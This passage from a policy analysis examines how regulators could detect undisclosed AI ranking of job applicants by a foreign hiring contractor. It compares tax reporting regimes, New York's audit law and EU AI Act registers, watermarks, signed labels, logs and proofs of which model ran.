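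The member states seem to have resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text appeared to drop it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers that position's effects on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament had yet to settle its own position, and the final negotiations cannot start until it does. The existing Article 22 continues to apply.

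### How to tell whether a reviewer only signs

Suppose an inspector has learned that the contractor in arrangement C uses AI and wants to know whether its recruiters do any real work. In this invented example, the Lyon firm sends the contractor 100,000 applications a year, 100 for each of 1,000 vacancies, and gets back five names per vacancy. It pays €50,000 a year for this.

**Minutes per file** can be estimated from the contractor's price, which in the Lyon case comes to €0.50 per applicant. At €10 an hour for recruiters, that would buy three minutes per file if the whole price went on wages, or one minute if a third did. Reading every file for six minutes would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time recruiters for a year, and cost €100,000. So the invoice alone shows that nobody read every file with care.

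That is useful evidence, but it does not prove a rubber stamp. Recruiters who have never used AI also skim, and many applications fail within seconds because the applicant lacks a required licence. The inspector would learn more from the time spent on the 20 or so plausible files for each vacancy, but only the contractor's own logs would show it.

**The share of rankings overturned** is a misleading measure, though it is the most obvious one. The table compares two contractors whose recruiters each change 2% of the names on the AI's shortlists.

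| | Good model, careful reviewers | Poor model, hasty reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the AI's shortlists | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Names that do not belong there | 125 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Names changed | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong names that reach Lyon | 25 | 900 |

The overturn rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the chance that a reviewer catches an error, so a low rate may mean that reviewers miss errors or that the model makes few. A fixed threshold would also be easy to meet. If the law required contractors to change at least 10% of names, a contractor could swap the fifth and sixth candidates at every second vacancy. That would change 500 of the 5,000 names and take a few hours a year. Firms do much the same when they hire a token director to satisfy a substance law.

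Two better measures need the contractor's cooperation. The first is to plant errors by moving 20 clearly unsuitable applicants onto the shortlists before the review. The careful recruiters should catch about 16 of them and the hasty ones about two. The second is a blind sample, in which recruiters draw up shortlists for 20 vacancies without seeing the ranking. Suppose they match 60% of the AI's names when working blind and 98% when they can see the ranking. The 38-point gap is the ranking's effect on their choices, whether or not the ranking is good. If they instead match 95% when working blind, the AI is hardly influencing them. At six minutes a file, the blind sample takes 200 hours and costs €2,000.

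**Access to the underlying facts** limits what any reviewer can achieve. Even a conscientious recruiter who sees only names and scores can catch almost no errors. The lender in SCHUFA was in this position and could not have explained the score. The draft guidelines contain a similar standard for one of the Article 6(3) exemptions, which requires "proper" review to be meaningful and comprehensive and to consider the facts behind the original assessment.

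Recruiters must be able to depart from the ranking in practice as well as on paper. If approving a list takes one click and changing a name requires a written justification and a manager's consent, few recruiters on an hourly target will change anything. An inspector can check this in the contractor's software and pay rules, which were in place before anyone knew of an inspection.

Together, these facts resemble the signs of abuse in the Danish cases. A contractor that passes on nearly every ranking unchanged and within a minute, with too few staff to have done the work, is like a holding company that forwards a dividend. But a contractor with an excellent model has an innocent reason to pass on its rankings, and a holding company has no equivalent reason to forward a dividend. The blind sample therefore matters more than the overturn rate.

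The Lyon firm or an authority could test the contractor by sending it fictitious job applications, as researchers already do to detect discrimination. A person should always reject an application that is full of phrases copied from the advertisement but describes an impossible career. If the contractor keeps shortlisting such applications, nobody is reading them. Rejections would not show that a person is reading them, since a good model would reject them too, and the test will become less useful as models improve. Firmer technical proof of AI use depends on records, which a later section covers.

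### The costs for honest firms

The usual objection to substance rules is that firms cannot tell in advance whether they are complying. An honest recruiter in Lyon might buy shortlists from a foreign agency whose staff use an AI tool well. The recruiter doesn't know how often the staff catch the tool's errors, and two years later an authority may decide that their review was inadequate. Some recruiters would drop a good foreign supplier to avoid that risk, with no benefit to applicants.

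One reply is that vagueness has a use, because careful firms can read a bright line closely and avoid it, as the example of the 10% threshold shows. In *Cadbury Schweppes*, the CJEU protected any subsidiary that did real business, so the uncertainty fell mainly on groups close to the line. A stronger reply applies only to influence tests, under which the Lyon recruiter needs to know whether AI ranks the applicants. It can ask about that and cover it in the contract. The hard judgements about minutes and catch rates arise mostly under laws that exempt a proper human review.

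Litigation is slow and expensive whatever the wording. In one of the Danish cases, the Danish Supreme Court ruled in January 2023 on dividends from 2005 and 2006, mostly for the tax authority. The woman in SCHUFA complained in October 2018, and the CJEU decided five years later. The Lyon firm's maximum fine is €600,000, so an authority has little reason to spend years proving how a foreign contractor's recruiters work, and its best reason would be to set a precedent.

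A presumption would make such cases cheaper. Under the 2019 substance laws, a company with high-risk intellectual property is presumed to fail the substance test unless it proves otherwise. A similar rule could presume that a shortlist is an AI output if the price was too low to pay for a human reading, and require the buyer to show how the work was done. The authority would have the initial evidence that the CJEU required in *Eqiom*, and it could collect that evidence in Lyon. An honest agency could rebut the presumption with a blind sample for about €2,000. The main weakness is that a contractor that knows the threshold can charge more on the invoice and return the difference to the Lyon firm in some other way.

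## Requiring firms to report

An inspector can use the price of a shortlist as evidence against the Lyon firm only if the inspector knows that the firm buys shortlists abroad. A reporting mandate would provide that information without an investigation. Such a mandate is a duty to tell an authority or the public about certain activities, whether or not they are lawful. Tax authorities already rely on several large mandates, and economists have measured some of their effects.

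### What tax authorities learn from reports

Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million file a country-by-country report, which the OECD introduced in 2015. The report gives the group's revenue, profit, tax paid, number of employees and tangible assets in each country. The parent company sends it to its own tax authority, which shares it with the other countries where the group operates. No outside auditor has to confirm the figures.

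The scanner group is too small to have to file. A group eight times its size would have to file, and the row for its 5% country would show €240 million of profit next to one or two employees. An authority can't change the tax bill on that evidence alone, but can use it to decide whom to audit. Some groups also have to publish such figures. Banks in the EU have done so since 2015, and Ward (2026), in *Country-by-country tax reporting. Who is dodging what and where?*, reports that Australia's tax office released its first batch of data on multinationals in November 2026.

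Banks report accounts that customers hold abroad. Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which governments agreed in 2014, banks and other financial institutions identify customers who are tax residents of another country. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a policy brief for the research institute EU Tax Observatory, explains that the bank reports each balance, along with interest, dividends and the proceeds of sales, to the tax authority where it operates. That authority forwards the data once a year to the customer's home country. If a Swiss bank reports €6,000 of interest and the customer's French tax return shows no foreign income, a computer can find the gap before anyone suspects the customer.

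By 2022, tax authorities in 118 places were taking part. The United States does not take part and runs its own system, which it backed with a threat to withhold tax on payments to foreign banks that refused to report.

Other rules make people report tax avoidance schemes. The United States adopted the first in 1984, according to *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, Villanueva and Lorenzo, 2026), an article from the campaign group Tax Justice Network. At first, promoters who sold tax shelters had to report, and from 2000 taxpayers did too. Later laws identify reportable schemes by warning signs, known as hallmarks, such as an adviser demanding secrecy or charging a fee that rises with the tax saved.

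The EU's version is DAC6, an amendment to its directive on administrative cooperation in tax. As Matheson's *Recasting DAC* explains, advisers and other intermediaries must report cross-border transactions that have a listed hallmark. If no intermediary has to report, the taxpayer must. The report goes to a national tax authority and then into a directory that all member states can read.

| | Who files | Who receives it | How an authority can check it |
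|---|---|---|---|
| Country-by-country report | Parent company of a large group | Its tax authority, then those of other countries | Against the accounts of local subsidiaries |
| Common Reporting Standard | Banks and other financial institutions | Their tax authority, then the customer's | Against the customer's tax return |
| DAC6 | Advisers, or the taxpayer | National authority, then an EU directory | By auditing the scheme |

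### Reports on foreign accounts

Before the CRS, tax havens shared information only on request. In 2009 the G20 countries pressed them to sign treaties under which an authority could ask about a particular taxpayer. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, compared the deposits that residents of each country held in havens that had signed a treaty with that country and in havens that had not. A treaty reduced the deposits by about 11%, but the money mostly moved to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country, and little returned home. The treaties were also weak because an authority had to suspect someone before it could ask.

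*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compares cross-border deposits in havens with those elsewhere from 2014 to 2017 to measure the effect of automatic reporting. They reasoned that the common reporting standard (CRS) should not reduce deposits in ordinary countries. Haven deposits fell by 11.5%. The United States, which had not joined the CRS, became an attractive place to put the money.

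The two studies found almost the same fall in deposits. After 2009, however, the remaining deposits stayed hidden unless someone asked about them, whereas under the CRS the owner's tax authority receives the balance every year. Parrinello reports that total offshore wealth has not fallen since the CRS began, but Danish data suggest that the exchange of bank information closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Counting only the money that moved would therefore understate the effect of automatic reports.

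Denmark is probably a favourable case. Parrinello cites a 2023 study in which strong enforcement by a haven increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect. Across tax havens, the wealth that institutions report is about 40% below estimates of what is there. Researchers have traced several of the gaps:

- Tax authorities can match 82% to 96% of the accounts that individuals hold directly. In Denmark and Britain they could match only 60% of the passive companies, which mainly hold investments, to their true owners.
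- A company that does real business need not name its owners. The company itself declares whether it qualifies, and the bank is supposed to check.
- At one Isle of Man bank, the bank did not itself have to report 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries. The rules passed the duty to funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which the customers controlled.
- About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the CRS did not cover.

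The Isle of Man case is the most relevant to AI because reports meant to come from a third party had become customers' reports about themselves.

### Reports that companies make about themselves

Country-by-country reports have had smaller or less certain effects. *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi 2020) compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. Groups that had to file had effective tax rates one to two percentage points higher, but there was only limited evidence that they shifted less profit.

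De Simone and Olbert used the same threshold in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (2022). Groups that had to report increased their investment and employment in European countries with preferential tax regimes, and simplified their structures. Some seem to have responded to the requirement to list profits and employees for each country by moving employees to where their profits were, much as companies in the zero-tax islands could satisfy a substance law by adding staff.

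Requiring firms to publish their reports may put more pressure on them. Overesch and Wolff (2021), in *Financial Transparency to the Rescue*, found that multinational banks in the EU paid more tax than unaffected banks after they had to publish their figures, especially those with operations in tax havens. But a 2020 study of the same rule, by Joshi and four colleagues, found less profit shifting by the banks' financial subsidiaries and no clear change in overall tax avoidance.

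The clearest failure is Chile's 2011 reform, which greatly expanded what multinationals had to report about payments abroad, made transfer pricing rules easier to enforce and gave the tax authority more resources, according to the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous' *Tax Enforcement* (2022). In *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning*, Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues used tax and customs records to compare how affected and unaffected firms changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The reform did not reduce multinationals' transfers to lower-tax countries or significantly raise the tax they paid.

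The tax advice business did grow. The researchers interviewed advisers and examined employment histories. The interviews also revealed a common planning strategy, which the researchers then confirmed in the data. Once firms had to document their prices, they apparently paid advisers to document prices that would pass review.

By contrast, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) attributes €5.6 billion of extra tax a year to country-by-country reports and only €1.2 billion to the exchange of account data and other income records. Corporate profit shifting involves large sums, so even a small effect on it could bring in more tax. But according to the evaluation, results are hard to attribute to these data because authorities combine them with national records. The comparisons around the €750 million threshold isolate the effect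 of the reports better.

Bank reports have three advantages over the Chilean ones. They come from someone other than the taxpayer, a computer can match them to a tax return, and they cover most places where the money could go. The American gap and the Isle of Man case suggest what happens when one of these advantages is missing.

Reports also differ in what they can prove. An undeclared account is a breach once the authority knows about it, but a 30% royalty remains open to argument even after the company reports it. A reporting duty can help establish whether the contractor in arrangement C ran an AI ranking, which is a matter of fact, like the existence of an account. It will help less in judging whether the contractor's recruiters reviewed the ranking properly, which is closer to a dispute over a transfer price.

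### The retreat from scheme reporting

Authorities have no matching record to check a DAC6 report against, and whether a scheme must be reported is not a simple question of fact. The Commission's evaluation found that advisers and authorities interpret DAC6 differently, and that some information arrives as free text, which is hard to process. The form does not require the adviser to name any non-EU country involved, so an authority may learn that a company has a cross-border scheme without learning where the money goes.

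Vlasceanu and Valério (2026), in *Less Red Tape, Same Transparency?*, write that generic hallmarks such as confidentiality clauses and standard documents mostly captured low-risk arrangements but accounted for up to 35% of all reports. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026), adopted in June, would drop these hallmarks, give advisers 90 days to report instead of 30, and make clear that advisers must say when a non-EU country is involved. The Commission estimates that complying with DAC6 costs up to €340 million a year.

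A larger cut in the proposal would exempt from reporting around 3,000 multinational groups that fall under the 15% global minimum tax. Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation* (2026) says this would save about €300 million a year. The Commission reasons that these groups have less to gain from avoidance under a minimum tax. That is consistent with the two-country model of profit shifting, but the groups with the most profit to shift would stop reporting their schemes.

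The Tax Justice Network's article describes a decline in mandatory reporting of avoidance schemes. Its data come from an index that scores countries' laws, so the decline is presumably in legal duties to report, not in the number of schemes. The group campaigns for more disclosure, but the Commission's proposal supports its account of how policy is changing.

Britain's early scheme-reporting regime has a more hopeful record. The tax authority's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* reports that tax lost to avoidance fell by around half in six years. Big accountancy firms and banks left the market, and small promoters selling online took it over. Scheme reporting was only one of several measures in those years, so the fall can't all be attributed to it. The remaining sellers resemble the obscure contractor in arrangement C, who has little reputation to lose.

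### Why silence proves nothing in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use an automated tool to screen job candidates. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences between races and sexes. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 students to search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

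These figures don't establish mass evasion, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a test 25% is covered. If it changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it isn't, even if the ranking of candidates barely changes. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided.

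The compliance rate therefore depends on a number that nobody has:

| Employers with a covered tool, out of 267 | Audits found | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (5%) | 14 | 100% |
| 53 (20%) | 14 | 26% |
| 160 (60%) | 14 | 9% |

*Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an observer can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. It lists seven possible reasons for a missing report, from having no tool to having an audit and deciding not to publish it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Auditors told the researchers about clients who had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Publishing a bad result could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost more than the city's fine.

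One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. The law therefore changed the hiring process for applicants to those New York jobs, but a count of published audits would not show this.

New York State's chief auditor, the Comptroller, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's summary. The city received two complaints in two years. The auditors also made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, and staff sent only three to the right place.

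DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the auditors as calling enforcement "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, but better hotlines won't help applicants who never learn that an employer used an AI tool.

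### Registers of AI systems

The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) creates a public database of high-risk systems. Under Article 49, a provider must register most of the high-risk systems the Act lists before selling them or putting them into service. Providers of exempted systems must still register them under the 2026 amendments, despite earlier pressure to remove that duty. However, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, these providers now have to supply less information.

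Requiring providers to register the exemptions they rely on partly solves New York's problem, because authorities can then see who has claimed one. But a provider that decides its tool isn't a recruitment tool at all files nothing, and its silence is as ambiguous as a New York employer's.

The database also records systems rather than individual decisions. Bauer Group's *EU Database Registration* lists what an entry contains, including the system's purpose and the member states where the provider offers it. Entries do not include where the system runs or how many people it has assessed. Public authorities have to register their use of a high-risk system, but private deployers such as the Lyon firm do not. Under arrangement A, the firm would appear as the provider of its own tool. Under arrangement C, the contractor denies having an AI system, so nobody registers one.

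Even a government can struggle to make its own offices report the algorithms they use. In Britain, the Guardian reported in November 2024 that the national register held only nine records, and that no central department had added one since the government announced that registration would be mandatory. New York City agencies report their tools each year, but state auditors criticised the city again in 2026 for relying on agencies to report themselves. By April, the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (City & State, 2026). Public offices don't profit from hiding a tool, and they answer to the government that wants the list, so a private contractor abroad will probably report less.

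### A cross-border report for the Lyon firm

A reporting duty for the Lyon firm should cover every assessment of applicants prepared abroad, whether people or AI made it. If the firm had to report only when it used AI, it could stay silent and later say it thought people at its contractor did the work.

The firm in France would have to report, so no foreign government would need to cooperate. The duty should depend on how many people a firm assesses, because the €750 million revenue threshold for country-by-country reports would exclude the Lyon firm and most recruiters. Any firm that assesses more than, say, 10,000 applicants a year would have to file, even if only to report that no work took place abroad. To hide a foreign contractor, a firm would then have to make a false statement, which is easier to prove than a wrong opinion about whether the law applies.

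Under arrangement C, the invented report for 2028 might look like this:

| Line | Entry | Who else has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the year | 100,000 applicants, 1,000 vacancies, 5,000 names shortlisted | Job boards, recruitment software company |
| Countries where others prepared them | One, outside the EU, for all 100,000 | Contractor |
| Vendors, owners and fees | One contractor, €50,000 | Bank, accounts auditor |
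| AI used at any stage | None, according to the contractor's signed statement | Contractor |
| Warning signs | Price of €0.50 per applicant | Authority, from the lines above |

The firm already has most of this information. EU data protection law requires it to tell applicants who will receive their data, at least by category, and whether the data will leave the Union. The form should name the countries and use numbers and fixed choices, since free text has made DAC6 reports hard to use.

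Some arrangements would require a fuller report within 90 days of the first delivery, in which the firm explains how the contractor works and attaches the contract. Suitable warning signs would be:

- The fee is too low to pay people to read the files.
- Shortlists arrive faster than the contractor's stated number of staff could prepare them.
- The contractor will not state in writing whether it uses AI, or the contract stops the client from asking.
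- The contractor passes the work to a firm in another country.
- The firm moved the work abroad within a year of the date when its duties under the AI Act began.

The last sign, a low fee, would also catch firms that moved the work abroad for cheaper labour, so it should count only when another sign is present. Suppose that 1,000 firms report that foreign staff assess their applicants without AI, and that 50 of these reports are false. A low fee appears in 80% of the false reports and 20% of the true ones. Fast delivery appears in 70% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones. For simplicity, the two signs occur independently within each group.

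| Trigger | Firms flagged | False reports among them | False reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fee | 230 | 40 (17%) | 10 |
| Low fee and fast delivery | 47 | 28 (60%) | 22 |

Using the low fee alone, an inspector would visit about six firms to find one false report. Requiring both signs cuts that to fewer than two, but misses 22 of the 50. An authority with few inspectors would prefer to require both signs at first. It should also check some unflagged firms at random, because contractors will learn the signs and can easily delay a finished list by a day.

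The penalty for a false report matters as much as the form. The AI Act already sets a fine for misleading answers to an authority's request, but the most it could fine the Lyon firm is 1% of turnover, which is €200,000 and less than the €300,000 the firm might save by not complying. The EU's tax reporting has a similar weakness. The Commission proposed minimum penalties for failures to report, but the member states rejected them.

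### Who could play the part of the bank

The line about AI matters most, and in the example it depends entirely on the contractor's word. Under the CRS, the bank can confirm an account because it holds the money and keeps records for its own business. A large bank also risks more by lying than it could earn from one customer, and the authority where it operates can inspect it. No party in arrangement C meets all these conditions, but several could confirm parts of the report.

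Banks can confirm that the Lyon firm paid a foreign contractor. The EU's payment database would often miss the payment, because payment firms report only recipients of more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter. A contractor paid monthly by eight French clients would receive 24 and go unreported. An authority could still ask the Lyon firm's bank, once it has a name to ask about.

Auditors already examine the accounts of a French firm of this size. They could confirm the vendors and fees for little extra cost, which would make it hard to leave a contractor off the list. But they cannot tell how the contractor's staff spend their day.

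**AI companies** that sell access to their models could in principle report customers who process large numbers of job applications. Like banks that report their customers, they would be outside the arrangement they report. But they would have to examine what customers send, including confidential files, and a contractor could avoid being reported by downloading a model and running it itself.

Recruitment software companies are the closest match to banks that report to a tax authority. Many recruiters receive and store applications in systems that these companies run for many customers. If the contractor's staff work inside the system, the software company can see how many files they opened. Suppose it reports that they opened 6,000 of 100,000 files in the year, while the contractor says that people read all 100,000. An authority could compare the two numbers automatically, as tax authorities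 compare a bank's report with a tax return.

The contractor could avoid this check by downloading all the files at once and working elsewhere, because the software company would then see only the download. But a download of 100,000 applications to another country is worth reporting, and the authority could treat it as a warning sign. If the Lyon firm built its own system, it would be confirming its own report, like the customers in the Isle of Man who controlled the firms that reported on them. Without a separate software company, the authority would need the contractor's system logs or some other record sent with the shortlist.

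## Requiring a record of where a decision came from

In a report on arrangement C, the Lyon firm can only repeat its contractor's claim that people ranked the applicants. A provenance requirement is a duty to keep or attach evidence of how and where an output was made, and by what system. That evidence would replace the contractor's claim.

The evidence can take three forms. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the output. A signed label is a note attached to the file. A log is a record kept by whoever ran the system. Watermarks and labels travel to Lyon with the output, while a log stays with the contractor.

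### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

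Under the Code, most files need both a signed label and a watermark. Plain text, such as a chat reply, has nowhere to put a label, so a watermark is enough. Plain text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark, because current methods cannot mark it reliably. Signatories may also log their outputs, but a log alone does not satisfy the Code.

The European Commission's July guidelines exclude most of what a hiring tool produces from the marking duty:

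- short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words;
- output that only selects or ranks existing content, such as a music playlist;
- output that one machine sends to another and no person sees.

An applicant's score is a short sequence of numbers. A ranked list of names seems to fall under the second exclusion, since it puts existing applications in order. A CV summary would need a mark if it were long enough, because the guidelines treat summaries as new content. Providers do not have to record the full history of any output.

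The marking duty is meant to keep people from mistaking AI-made content for human work, not to trace decisions. The contractor in arrangement C could send unmarked AI rankings to Lyon and apparently still comply.

### Why a decision can hardly carry a watermark

Even if the law required a mark on every ranking, there would be nowhere to put it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that shows this most clearly. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the previous token to sort the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then nudges the model towards green tokens. Anyone who knows the sorting rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. A writer who doesn't know the rule will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts.

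The test compares the count with chance:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

- T is the number of tokens in the text.
- G is the number of green ones.
- γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4. They calculate that about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

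Suppose that a quarter of the vocabulary is green and that the nudge makes half of the model's tokens green. Then z grows with the square root of the length:

| Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens with the mark | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | at most 1 | at most 1.73 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 48 | 12 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 8.2 |

The text needs 48 tokens to reach the threshold. A "yes" or "no" is only one token, and even an unmarked answer would be green a quarter of the time.

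Short texts also produce more false alarms than the formula predicts. The exact chance that 48 unmarked tokens include 24 or more green ones is about 17 in 100,000, five times the formula's figure. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test also flagged unmarked texts of 200 tokens more often than theory predicts.

To detect a mark, the text must be long enough and the model must have had a real choice of words. Nearly everyone who begins "The quick brown fox" continues the same way, which leaves no word choice for a mark to change. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token texts with a stronger mark, and most of the texts they missed were predictable passages.

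Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, watermarks text with a newer method that Google DeepMind developed. The method uses a secret key to choose between words that would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that this method has the same limit, since there is no choice to make after "2 + 2 =", for example.

A shortlist consists almost entirely of names, and the model can't replace a name with a synonym that the watermark favors. It can only choose whom to list, so a strong watermark would change who gets an interview.

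A year of shortlists could carry a weak mark where the choice between applicants is arbitrary. Suppose that a tool often finds two applicants exactly level for fifth place and breaks the tie with a secret key instead of a coin toss. If half of the possible outcomes count as green and the key always picks a green one, z reaches 4 after 16 ties. The Lyon firm fills 1,000 vacancies a year, so it would probably have enough ties. But the inspector would need to know which cases were ties, and the tool's maker would have to build in the mark, so a contractor hiding its use of AI would choose a tool without one.

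### Written reasons and who can check them

The client could ask the contractor for 60 words of reasons for each of the five people on a shortlist. Every list would then come with about 400 tokens of free text, enough to test for a watermark. If the test were positive, a contractor that had promised human work would have to explain the result.

There could be an innocent explanation, however. Recruiters in Lisbon might read every file, write their notes in Portuguese and have Claude translate them into French. The European Commission's guidelines exempt translations from the duty to mark AI-generated text, but Anthropic marks them because Claude chooses every word. The watermark shows that Claude probably worked on the text at some point, but it contains nothing about the user or the purpose, so it can't show who ranked the applicants.

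A dishonest contractor could easily avoid the test. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may disappear when someone heavily rewrites the text or mixes it with other writing. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that, for six older Claude models, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control how the model picks words. A contractor that runs a downloaded model also controls the software that adds the mark, so it can usually switch the mark off.

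An inspector usually needs help from the company that holds the detection key. Under the Code, signatories must give market surveillance authorities free access to their detectors, and Anthropic already offers regulators access to a preview. If an inspector doesn't know which company's model produced a text, they may for now have to try one detector after another. Signatories have until February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

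Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, examined how well an outsider can detect a watermark without the key. Claude models copied a sentence containing a number and then chose one of four words, because a watermark should make the model's favourite word depend on the digits before it. The published version of this test found nothing in ten set-ups on a model that Anthropic describes as watermarked. A redesigned version did find an effect, with the favourite word's probability varying by 0.57 with the digits, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time.

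The result was still inconclusive under the plan set in advance, because the watermarked model refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers much more often than others. An unmarked open model also varied by 0.59 on a similar test. Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, and one of them developed the same pattern, which supports the watermark explanation. An inspector in Lyon has only a folder of finished shortlists and cannot send a live model thousands of chosen questions, as Desyatirikov could.

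### Labels that come off

When Claude creates a picture or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a signed label that follows an open standard called C2PA. The company computes a code from the file's contents with a secret key, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. A valid label shows who issued it and that nobody has changed the file since.

A missing label does not show whether AI was used, because the label disappears if someone converts the file, saves it again in some programs or takes a screenshot. In arrangement C, a recruiter could also type the five names into an email or sign a new document.

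Labels are more useful to a firm that wants to prove where a decision came from. The vendor in arrangement B could sign each score, along with the time and its system's name and version, and the Lyon firm could store the signed scores. A law could also forbid recruiters to act on unsigned assessments. The contractor in arrangement C would then sign a statement that its staff had made the list. The statement could still be false, but the contractor couldn't later deny having made it.

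### Logs of the process

From December 2027, a high-risk recruitment system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs, including identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers.

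The Act is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that these logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment, where the reviewer's name and the time spent on each file would be the most useful entries in arrangement C.

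Six months is also a short time to keep a log. The woman in the SCHUFA case waited five years for a ruling, and if a rejected applicant learns of the AI after eight months, the firm may already have lawfully deleted the log.

The larger difficulty is who holds the logs. The Lyon firm controls them only under arrangement A, and under C the contractor denies that there is any AI system to log.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the whole chain behind a decision, from the data that went into it, through each step, to its effects. They note that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one organisation or country to another. They warn that technology can supply evidence but cannot solve the problem of accountability by itself.

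For the Lyon firm, the chain might run like this:

1. The firm records that it sent 100 applications for a vacancy.
2. The contractor records that it received them, which system ranked them and what ranking came out.
3. Each recruiter's changes go into the record with a name and a time.
4. The firm records the list it received and whom its client interviewed.

Such a chain would partly give AI inspectors a second set of records to compare with the first, which they now lack and tax inspectors have. If the Lyon firm sent 100 applications and the contractor logged 60, somebody has to explain the other 40.

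The contractor could rewrite its log before an inspection. To make such changes detectable, it could send the Lyon firm a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the log with every shortlist. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one letter of the file changes. An inspector could later ask for the logs of 20 vacancies chosen at random and check them against the hashes. A match would prove that nobody had altered the logs since the hashes were sent, but not that the logs were true. The contractor could have software invent plausible reading times for every file as it went along.

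At one megabyte per application, a year of records for 100,000 people would take up 100 gigabytes and cost a few euros a month to store. Protecting that personal data for longer and negotiating access with a foreign supplier would each cost more.

### Proving which model ran

Some newer methods don't rely on the contractor's honesty about which system it used. One is a cryptographic proof, a piece of data that lets anyone check that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without seeing the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

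Proving all 100,000 of the Lyon firm's scores, at 15 minutes each, would take 25,000 hours on a specialised chip. At €2 an hour, this would cost €50,000, as much as the contractor charges for the whole service. Later systems are probably faster. The contractor could also use fingerprints to fix all its scores in advance, then prove only a random 1% of them for €500.

Some chips offer a way to record which program ran that needs less computing. They run the program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying it. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, this slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. But the signature relies on a secret key inside the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025 by researchers including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted such keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack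 requires physical access to the machine, which a contractor has if it runs its own servers but not if it rents computing from a large cloud company. A statement from a rented server would therefore be more credible.

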